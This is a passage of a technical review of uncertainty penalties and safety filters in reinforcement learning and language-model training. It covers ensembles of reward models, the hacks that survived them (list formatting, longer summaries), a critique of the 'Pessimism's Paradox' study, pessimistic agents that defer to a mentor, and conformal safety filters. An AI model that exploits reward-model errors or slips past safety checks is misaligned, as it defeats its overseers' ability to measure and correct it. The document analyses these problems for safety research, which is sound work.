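before rescaling, where $\hat R$ is the estimated reward and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move. With $\hat R=1$ and $\beta=1$, a variance of 1 gives a factor of 2.7. If the agent wrongly believes the variance is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The policy then concentrates on options whose uncertainty it has underestimated.

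### How far the premises hold

An agent that searches less is less likely to find the penalty's mistakes. In the example with 10,000 overrated actions, suppose the agent compares the familiar action with a random sample of the others. A sample of 10 has a 1% chance of including at least one of the ten actions the penalty missed. The chance rises to 10% for a sample of 100 and 65% for a sample of 1,000. Training by gradient ascent searches more efficiently because it follows the slope of the penalized score instead of sampling actions at random.

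The curse is also weaker when the errors of different actions are correlated. If all actions share a component that accounts for 90% of the variance in their errors, it shifts every estimate equally and doesn't affect the choice. Among 10,000 actions, this reduces the selection effect from 3.9σ to 1.2σ. Correlation between the members of an ensemble strengthens the curse, because members that make the same mistake about an action don't disagree about it.

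A penalty that grows with distance from the data can limit how far the agent searches. Suppose no predicted value exceeds 100, the penalty is 10 per unit of distance, and a familiar action scores 50 after its penalty. Then no action more than five units from the data can outscore it. Within five units, the penalty must still be at least as large as the prediction errors, which requires a suitable measure of distance. If predicted values have no upper limit, the penalty has to grow faster than they do, or the penalized score will keep rising with distance.

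In the exploitative rollouts of Lu and colleagues, the penalties ranked errors less well on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper, so the evidence on whether real estimates contain exploitable errors is mixed.

### Reward models as a test case

Language models provide the best-documented case of optimizing against a learned estimate. A reward model is a network that scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and it learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. Usually, the probability that people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ depends on the difference between the scores:

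$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}$$

Developers mainly use a reward model's scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses, or to keep the highest-scoring of $N$ generated responses (best-of-N selection). The prompt is the state and the response is the action. Reward hacking occurs when the language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

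Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty limits the search but doesn't depend on where the reward model is uncertain, so researchers have tried adding ensembles of reward models.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and trained each on a different resample of a set of comparisons between summaries. The copies' combined predictions were well calibrated, so when they gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time.

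To test the disagreement separately, they trained another model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on labels drawn from those probabilities and compared its members' disagreement with the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42 members. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a correlation of 0.36 means that the more uncertain of two predictions has the larger error about 62% of the time.

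As in Hoffmann and Elster's simulation, noise made up so much of the total uncertainty that good calibration revealed little about the ensemble's disagreement. Here the noise arose because people often prefer different summaries. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to ask people about also worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

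### Ensembles that differ in pretraining

Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, especially ensembles that combined their members' scores pessimistically. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) say in *Helping or Herding?* that the study used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones and didn't test ensembles whose members differ in their pretraining.

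Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual mistakes.

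The 25 reward models were similarly accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses on the first two tasks, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made their rankings diverge further, particularly with a weak KL penalty.

The researchers compared ensembles of five members that differed in pretraining with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. With the largest reward models and best-of-N selection, a larger reward model judged the chosen Reddit summaries to be better than the starting model's:

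| Scorer | Share of summaries judged better |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble differing only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Ensemble differing in pretraining | 90% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model that hadn't seen those comparisons also rated ensembles higher than single reward models. It detected more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences can miss some of the hacking.

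These results support ensembles, but not necessarily the use of disagreement as a penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the members' average score with that average minus the standard deviation, which is an uncertainty penalty with $\lambda=1$. The differences were small, and averaging was usually the best method or close to it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging away the members' individual errors. They didn't report a range of penalty weights, so a heavier penalty might have helped more.

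### Reward hacks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes in the language model's output that the ensembles didn't prevent. On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong.

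People slightly preferred longer summaries in the preference data, and training turned this into a large preference. Suppose five reward models learn that each extra sentence adds 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10 points. Ten extra sentences add 10 points to the average score but only 0.7 to the disagreement between the models, so a penalty with $\lambda=1$ removes 7% of the gain. The penalized score keeps rising with length unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 14, even if people stop wanting longer summaries after the second extra sentence.

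Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to reward models extrapolating in the same wrong direction far from the data. The evidence for this is stronger for longer summaries than for lists. Training against any one of the five ensemble members produced much longer Reddit summaries, but only three members raised the share of responses formatted as lists to about 50%. They demonstrated the hacks using the average of the members' rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how a strong penalty on disagreement would have affected the lists.

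### Making the members differ on purpose

Pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to get a diverse ensemble with less compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a pretrained network and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so an ensemble of five adds few parameters, about 1% of the total for their 7-billion-parameter model.

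They found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and added a term to the training loss to make the members differ. The term stacks one of the thin matrices from every member into a larger matrix $A$ and rewards a high value of

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

The ratio is the sum of the matrix's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is low when the members' matrices repeat each other and high when they point in many directions. Raising the ratio makes the members' weights differ, but doesn't guarantee that their scores will differ on a misleading response.

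Zhai and colleagues trained one language model against each kind of ensemble and tracked the ensemble's uncertainty as the model moved away from its starting point. The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly up to a KL divergence of 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from the over-optimized ones that appeared at a divergence of roughly 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range.

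A penalty on unfamiliar responses requires uncertainty to rise gradually, but a gradual rise doesn't show that the estimate ranks errors correctly. Uncertainty could rise for all responses during training without being higher for the bad ones. The diverse ensemble's improvement was also barely visible in standard calibration tests. For the smaller reward model, the calibration error was 0.480 with the ordinary ensemble and 0.481 with the diverse one, and the accuracies were identical.

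In Zhai and colleagues' summarization experiment, maximizing the diverse ensemble's average score eventually lowered the true reward. Subtracting the ensemble's uncertainty from that score eliminated the decline in runs with four random seeds. The "true" reward came from a larger reward model, which had also labelled the comparisons used to train the ensemble. The experiment therefore couldn't detect a policy that exploited errors shared by the ensemble and the larger model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the method may penalize good responses just outside the data too heavily.

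### One formula for three ways to combine scores

Coste and colleagues combined the scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$ of an ensemble in three ways: taking their mean $\mu$, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean, $\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from a single formula.

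Imagine an opponent who wants the response to score badly. The ensemble gives each member's score a probability of $1/K$, and the opponent may shift probability towards the low scores. Each shift costs $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the original probabilities. The expected score plus this cost, at the opponent's best choice, is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

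The result approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large, because the penalty on shifting is so high, and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero, because the penalty disappears. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

The rules can give very different results for the same response. If eight of ten members give it a score of 5 and the other two give it −5, the mean is 3, the lowest score is −5 and the variance is 16.

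| β | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −4.2 | −13.0 |

At $\beta=0.5$, the variance rule gives a score far below any member's. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the rule as a default for small ensembles, because they consider such ensembles too small to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

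They also propose setting $\lambda$ from $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty already in the language model's training objective. This would remove one setting to tune. But they acknowledge that the two weights have different purposes and needn't be equal, so the derivation doesn't determine how pessimistic the agent should be. The paper reports no experiments.

The formula also shows that no choice of rule can fix an error that all the members share. The opponent can only move probability between the members' scores, so the exact result never falls below the lowest score. If all ten members score a harmful response at 5, the mean, the minimum, the variance rule and the exact formula all give 5.

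### A penalty that reduced reward hacking

A penalty based on unfamiliarity can still penalize an action when all the members of an ensemble agree about it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested one such penalty, called caution, in best-of-N selection. They trained a predictor network to reproduce the internal features of a reward model on typical responses from the language model. The penalty for a new response is the predictor's squared error on that response. The method resembles random network distillation, but the predictor copies a trained network instead of a random one.

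The language model had 3 billion parameters and answered reasoning questions with known answers. Yu, Wu and Block trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, whose questions go beyond mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

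| Benchmark | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

In the first two columns, comparing more responses eventually made the chosen one worse, which is reward hacking. The penalty greatly reduced this decline. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with $N$, but its figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

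On both unfamiliar benchmarks, the agent did better with the penalty alone than with the penalty and reward model together. With the penalty alone, it ignored quality scores and chose the most typical response according to the predictor. Its better performance is strong evidence that the reward model was misleading on those questions, which makes them a weaker test of combining a penalty with a useful reward estimate. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward model to the penalty improved the result by less than a point.

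In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer lacked the required format for the final number, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. This suggests that the penalty detects a missing format, which is a useful warning on these problems, but a wrong answer in the usual format might get a small penalty.

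Accuracy depended heavily on which features the predictor copied. In one set of tests, the best accuracy at $N=512$ was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with those of a random network. A more accurate predictor could also make the penalty worse, apparently because it reproduced the features of unusual responses too well.

Best-of-$N$ selection also limits the search, because a response must appear among the $N$ candidates to be selected. Selection can therefore make any response at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the original language model. At $N=512$, a response that originally had a one-in-a-million probability has at most about a 0.05% chance of being selected. The language model didn't change, so it never learned to produce wrong answers that get a small penalty.

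### A report that conservative training made hacking worse

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model offline on preference data, each with a different weight on staying close to the original model. They then trained each version further to raise its average score from an ensemble of three reward models, and compared the scores with each version's accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage from reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the offline weight increased.

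The study tests whether a cautious starting point protects a model when later training doesn't penalize disagreement. That is a reasonable thing to test for the selection argument, because a conservative start doesn't correct the errors that a later search can find. The study doesn't test whether a penalty on disagreement works.

However, the design doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. The three versions also differed in the later training, because the weight that kept each model near its starting point depended on the offline weight. The paper reports no repeated runs. It calls the perfect ordering of the three results statistically significant, but chance alone would produce that order one time in six.

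The damage measure is a more serious problem. Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtract the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and add up only the positive differences. The difference was negative most of the time, which means the accuracy ratio was higher. They interpret this backwards, as a sign that the reward models overestimated performance.

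In the least conservative run, the difference fell to about −3 million, which a starting accuracy of zero would explain. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds about 0.00000012 to the starting value, so a later accuracy of 36% would become a ratio of about 3 million. No evaluation with a correct answer would then count toward the measure, however much the reward score had risen. Differences in the starting values could produce the reported ordering even if the three versions hacked the reward equally.

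The proposed mechanism also has weak support. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a model's responses less varied, which leaves it more exposed to the reward models' errors. But the measured variety was almost the same in all three versions, and the derivation in their appendix implies that variety should increase with the conservative weight. Disagreement did rise slightly, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the responses were closer to the reward models' training data.

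The study therefore gives little reason to doubt the caution result, which comes from a different use of pessimism. Training a language model against the caution score itself would test the selection argument more directly. The model could then learn to produce wrong answers whose features the predictor reproduces well, whereas selection can only pick from a fixed set of 512 responses.

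## Whether penalties can prevent rare catastrophic actions

Most results for uncertainty penalties are average scores, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose a policy wrecks the robot and earns nothing in one episode out of 1,000, and earns 100 points in each of the others. Its average is 99.9, only 0.1 below that of a policy that earns 100 every time. Two training runs of the same algorithm usually differ by more than that, so a benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem.

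*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a crashed robotic vehicle as well as larger disasters. It judges an agent by its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at the individual steps. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss shrink towards zero, which is too weak a standard for preventing catastrophes. If an agent runs for $T$ steps with a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each, the risk per step is 1% over 10,000 steps and 0.1% over a million. The average risk approaches zero as $T$ grows, but so does the chance of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe.

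### The arithmetic of rare misses

Let $p$ be the share of steps on which the policy proposes a catastrophic action, and $m$ the share of those proposals that the penalty fails to stop. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-pm)^T$$

Suppose the policy proposes a catastrophic action once in 1,000 steps and the penalty stops 99% of them. Then $pm$ is one in 100,000.

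| Steps | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 100,000 steps in 33 minutes. To keep the risk of a catastrophe below 1% over a million steps, the penalty would have to stop 99.999% of proposed catastrophic actions.

Training against the penalty lowers $p$ but may not lower $pm$. Suppose an untrained policy proposes 1,000 catastrophic actions per million steps and the penalty misses ten of them. The policy learns to avoid the 990 that the penalty catches. It then proposes only ten per million steps, but the penalty misses all ten, so $pm$ is unchanged. The product can even rise, because the agent searches for actions whose risk the penalty underestimates.

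Testing can't easily confirm that $pm$ is small enough. If a policy runs for $n$ steps without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on its risk per step is about $3/n$. Showing that the risk is below one in 100 million takes 300 million steps without a disaster, or 69 days at 50 steps a second. The test has to start again whenever the policy changes, and a disaster could happen during the test. An offline dataset can't replace this test, because it records a different policy's actions and may contain no disasters.

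### Penalties that are too weak or too strict

A high enough predicted reward can outweigh any finite penalty, so a penalty only raises the predicted reward at which the agent will take a catastrophic action. A larger $\lambda$ raises that threshold further, but it also increases the penalty on ordinary actions, which are never completely certain. Suppose every useful action has a predicted reward of 1 point and an uncertainty of 0.05, while standing still scores 0. With any $\lambda$ above 20, the agent stands still. If covering the worst error takes a $\lambda$ of 260, as in the earlier example of a valid bound, the safe setting makes this agent useless.

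### The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent without an uncertainty penalty. The agent starts with a countable collection of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It assigns each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step.

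To choose a policy, the agent ranks the models from most to least probable and selects them in that order until their combined probability exceeds a setting $\beta$. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any of the selected models, then chooses the policy with the highest score.

Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A bold policy is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under the three most likely models, and a cautious policy is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. An agent that averages over the models picks the bold policy. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimistic agent considers the top three models and picks the cautious policy, because its worst value under them is 0.4 and the bold policy's is 0. With $\beta=0.85$, it considers only the top two and picks the bold policy.

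The agent also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

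Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

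Here $\mu_E$ is a world-model that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its prior probability. (Cohen and Hutter write this probability as a product of two factors.)

The proof works because $\mu_E$ makes the same predictions as the true model until $E$ happens, so every observation before then changes the two models' probabilities by the same factor. As long as the probability of $\mu_E$ stays above $1-\beta$, the agent must include it among the models it considers. Any policy that causes $E$ immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, however much reward the other models predict. The agent picks another policy, or defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

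This avoids the pricing problem, but the required $\beta$ can be extreme. If $\mu_E$ has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. With $\beta=0.95$, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time, which would make the true model much more probable. That helps, but the probability of $\mu_E$ rises only in proportion, so if it started out a million times less likely than the true model, it remains a million times less likely.

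The proof also doesn't depend on $E$ being bad, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids harmless new events too, until the mentor has caused them. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, michaelcohen (2020), the paper's first author, admits that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that such an agent might always defer to the mentor. The theorem that deferring fades away holds for every $\beta$ below 1, but it puts no limit on how long this takes.

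But the agent doesn't simply imitate the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step, and heads earns twice as much reward as tails. No matter how pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

### What a five-network ensemble lacks

An ensemble doesn't meet the assumptions behind this agent's guarantee, even though taking the ensemble's lowest prediction resembles a small version of the agent.

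| What the proof assumes | What five trained networks provide |
|---|---|
| The true environment is one of the models | Five approximations, all of which may be wrong in the same way |
| For every relevant disaster, some model predicts it and otherwise matches the truth | Nothing in ordinary training produces such a model |
| Bayes' rule sets the models' probabilities, and the agent keeps updating them | Equal weights, usually fixed once training ends |
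| A mentor, whose policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, is always available | Offline agents usually have no mentor |

The rewards the agent actually receives must also stay above some positive minimum. Otherwise, it could keep deferring to the mentor because its worst-case value is zero. The designers also have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster.

The most important problem is that trained networks can leave out models that predict disaster. A Bayesian agent keeps any such model that observations have not ruled out, but training a network finds one function that fits the data and ignores others that fit equally well. Even five independent draws from the Bayesian agent's beliefs would be too few. If the models that predict disaster have a total probability of one in 1,000, five draws have a 0.5% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes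 about 3,000 draws.

Cohen and Hutter's agent can run on a real computer only with very simple sets of models. They hope practical approximations will preserve its safety, but michaelcohen concedes that an approximation might make it unsafe. The post suggests replacing the minimum over all models with an adversary that searches for a simple model that explains past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. This search might find models that predict disaster and that would never arise from random starting weights.

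### Conformal calibration

A more practical approach sets an alarm threshold for the uncertainty estimate using held-out data. Conformal calibration does this with very few assumptions about the estimate. Take $N$ held-out cases, compute a score for each, and sort the scores. To have a new score fall at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$, use the score with rank

$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$$

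where the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 cases and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 28th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same process as the other 30, it is equally likely to take any of the 31 ranks, so it lands among the lowest 28 with probability 28/31, or 90.3%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets. With 30 held-out cases, there is about a 4% chance that the threshold covers fewer than 80% of new cases. To guarantee that new cases exceed the threshold at most once in a million, one needs at least 999,999 held-out cases.

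The argument depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones, but the cases change as the agent learns. Suppose engineers calibrate a car's predictions on recordings at 30 km/h, and the policy then learns to drive at 90 km/h. The threshold's guarantee doesn't cover the new speed. Recalibrating would require data from the new policy, and the next round of training would change the policy again. An agent that avoids alarms also prefers actions that score just below the threshold, so its actions aren't a random sample even of the familiar ones.

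### A safety filter that uses a calibrated threshold

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* presents UNISafe, a safety filter method that uses conformal calibration. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action another policy proposes and replaces it if it looks unsafe. The filter doesn't use the task reward, so a high predicted reward can't prevent it from replacing an action.

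UNISafe works with a world model that learns from camera images. A classifier gives each predicted state a safety margin, which is negative for recognized failures such as a fallen block. The filter also treats a prediction as a failure if the disagreement of a separate ensemble exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The combined margin for features $z$ with uncertainty $u$ is

$$\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

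where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a state is

$$V(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z,u),\ \max_a V(z',u')\}$$

This value function keeps the lowest margin along a plan, whereas an ordinary one adds up rewards. If the margins are 0.5, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.9, the safety value is −0.2, even though their sum is positive. When the predicted next state has a safety value near or below zero, the filter switches to a fallback policy meant to keep the value high. If the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot halts and a person has to step in.

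For a robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers calibrated the threshold on 30 recorded trajectories, using the settings from the example above. There is then at least a 90% chance that a new trajectory like the recorded ones will stay below the threshold in at least 90% of its steps.

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not misses. The calibration data contain no unfamiliar cases, so they can't show how often the detector would miss one. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the same guarantee, but it would flag dangerous steps no more often than safe ones. Conformal calibration therefore doesn't bound $m$ in the earlier formula.

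Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the filter catches dangerous actions. In a simulated driving task where the training data never entered the failure region, the filter accepted about 5% of unsafe states and rejected 7% of safe ones. Calibration chose a good threshold for this task, but raising it by 0.3 made the filter accept more than half of the unsafe states.

A harder simulated task required a robot arm to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the others. The table shows the results for different filters from 1,000 starting positions.

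| What the filter treats as unsafe | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Recognized failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertain predictions only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Both, with UNISafe's uncertainty measure | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Both, with the spread of average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe's measure tries to remove the randomness of the outcome from the disagreement. UNISafe reports that this measure had the lowest failure rate, but the simpler spread had a slightly lower one. However, the spread was too cautious and left 28% of the attempts unfinished.

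Using the filter trained only on successes is the closest match to guarding against a catastrophe that nobody has recorded. That filter still failed in 28% of attempts, even though every failure should have been unfamiliar to it. UNISafe did better partly because its training data included labelled failures. Researchers can't collect examples of irreparable harm as freely as they can simulate dropped blocks.

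The researchers also trained a policy for this task offline with a graded uncertainty penalty and no filter. It failed in 63% of attempts, and in 95% when the blocks varied more in size, weight and friction. Adding the filter reduced these rates to 26% and 36%, though many attempts then went unfinished. The researchers conclude that a soft penalty isn't enough for safety. The result supports this, but they report results for only one penalty weight, $\lambda=0.5$, so a heavier penalty might have prevented more failures.

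UNISafe was tested on a real robot arm by replaying 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with a filter that did not use uncertainty estimates. This is a large improvement on a difficult task with real cameras, but an 8% failure rate is still far too high for preventing catastrophes, since it gives a 57% chance of at least one failure in ten independent attempts.

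The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the whole system is safe. The robot has to start in a familiar, safe state, and a prediction can be wrong even when its uncertainty is below the threshold. They also trained the fallback policy on imagined rollouts, where it could learn actions that lead to states with low estimated uncertainty. The calibration set contains only recorded trajectories, so the calibration guarantee doesn't cover those states.

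### UNIQ and the limits of rescaling

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applies conformal calibration to an ensemble of value functions. For each held-out step from state $s$ to $s'$, the method computes the gap between the two sides of the bootstrapping equation,

$$|r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)|$$

where $V$ is the ensemble's average value estimate. It takes a high quantile $\hat q$ of these gaps and divides the ensemble's spread at each state by $\hat q$. Where the result is high, training becomes more conservative.

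Dividing every spread by the same number makes different tasks comparable, but it doesn't turn the spread into a bound. Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a scale factor, not a guarantee for each state. He also notes that the coverage holds at calibration but not throughout training, because the value functions keep changing.

Even at that moment, the gap can be small while the error that matters, the error in the values themselves, is large. If the values of $s$ and $s'$ are both 50 too high and $\gamma=0.99$, the overestimates nearly cancel and add only 0.5 to the gap. A value function can therefore look well calibrated while greatly overestimating the value of a whole region of states. The calibration also doesn't change the deduction that UNIQ makes from its training targets, which is a constant $\kappa$ times the raw spread.

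On nine walking and running datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it builds on. The evidence that calibration helps is weaker. Removing it lowered the score on a Hopper dataset from 59.3 to 16.1, but this was a single run. The paper's main table gives an average of 101.6 on the same dataset over three runs, including the one that scored 59.3. Unless the figures come from different points in training, the other two runs would have had to average about 123, well above any other score in the table.

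Upadhyay's tests also show that a strict penalty can lower performance. On that Hopper dataset, the score was 13.7 with $\kappa=1$ and 58.1 with $\kappa=0$, and the final method uses $\kappa=0$ there. All of these scores are average returns, so they don't show whether UNIQ prevents rare disasters.

### Falling back and steering away

An agent that recognizes its uncertainty still needs something safe to do. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, studied this for a simulated vehicle avoiding a moving obstacle. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout, gave 100 predictions of the collision probability for each of 11 possible manoeuvres. The vehicle chose the manoeuvre with the lowest cost,

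$$200\,\mathrm{Var}(P)+25\,\mathbb{E}(P)+2\,t$$

where $P$ is the predicted collision probability and $t$ the remaining time to the goal.

Lütjens and colleagues preferred this graded cost to a controller that takes over when an alarm goes off, because sudden switches can make driving uncomfortable and unpredictable. Steering away from uncertain areas early should make these takeovers rarer. They also pointed out that stopping isn't always a safe fallback, for example on a highway.

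With this formula, however, a large enough time saving can still outweigh the penalty for a collision. If all 100 predictions agree that a collision is certain, the variance is zero and the penalty is 25, so saving more than 12.5 units of time would outweigh it. Lütjens and colleagues recognized this and advised choosing weights that keep the collision penalty above the time penalty.

The vehicle's uncertainty rose in tests with four kinds of sensor problems that were absent from its training. It had fewer collisions than a version without the variance term when the sensors were noisy, stopped reporting the obstacle's position, or stopped reporting the obstacle's speed. When the sensors dropped observations at random, both versions had about the same number of collisions.

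But when Lütjens and colleagues replaced the cooperative obstacles from training with ones that didn't make way, the uncertainty didn't rise significantly. The paper's opening example of a danger the method should detect was an uncooperative pedestrian. They suggest that the two kinds of obstacle may look alike from a distance, when both move in straight lines, or that dropout underestimated the uncertainty. Either way, the vehicle got no signal to be more careful.

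### Asking a mentor for help

If an agent can learn only by trying actions, no algorithm can guarantee safety. Plaut gives the example of two untried actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other leads to none. The agent can't tell them apart before trying one and can't undo a wrong choice, but a mentor can provide the missing information.

In the model that Plaut, Zhu and Russell analyse, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action. The agent never observes how risky its actions were. Their main assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. If $\mu(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $y$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

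$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

With $L=0.1$, using advice from a situation 0.01 away adds at most 0.001 to the risk at that step. That may be acceptable once, but over 1,000 such steps the chance of catastrophe could reach 63%.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent also needs to know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. For some such sets, the proof also requires that the situations the agent encounters aren't too concentrated in a few places.

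Under these assumptions, their algorithm's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the number of steps grows. So does the share of steps on which it asks for help, although the total number of questions can keep growing. This result is stronger than showing that the average extra risk shrinks, and it shows that asking for help can be enough even when mistakes are irreparable. But the algorithm doesn't make the agent safer than the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's risk may approach 5%.

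This agent uses distances between situations, which are much easier to compute than the beliefs about all possible worlds that Cohen and Hutter's agent uses. The algorithm works without being given $L$ or the features that make situations similar, but Plaut acknowledges that it relies on perfectly computed distances. Real detectors are noisy and can miss a relevant change entirely, as in the CoinRun experiments. The mentor also has to answer in time, so Plaut recommends that the agent do nothing or follow a safe fallback while it waits.

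Plaut also describes a 2026 result with Liaw for agents that have no mentor. At each step, the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which always gives a reward of zero. It tries the policy in fairly familiar situations first and then in less familiar ones, so that its mistakes don't do too much harm. This works if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and the reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. If the harm begins abruptly, as at the edge of a cliff, the agent gets no warning from less harmful mistakes.

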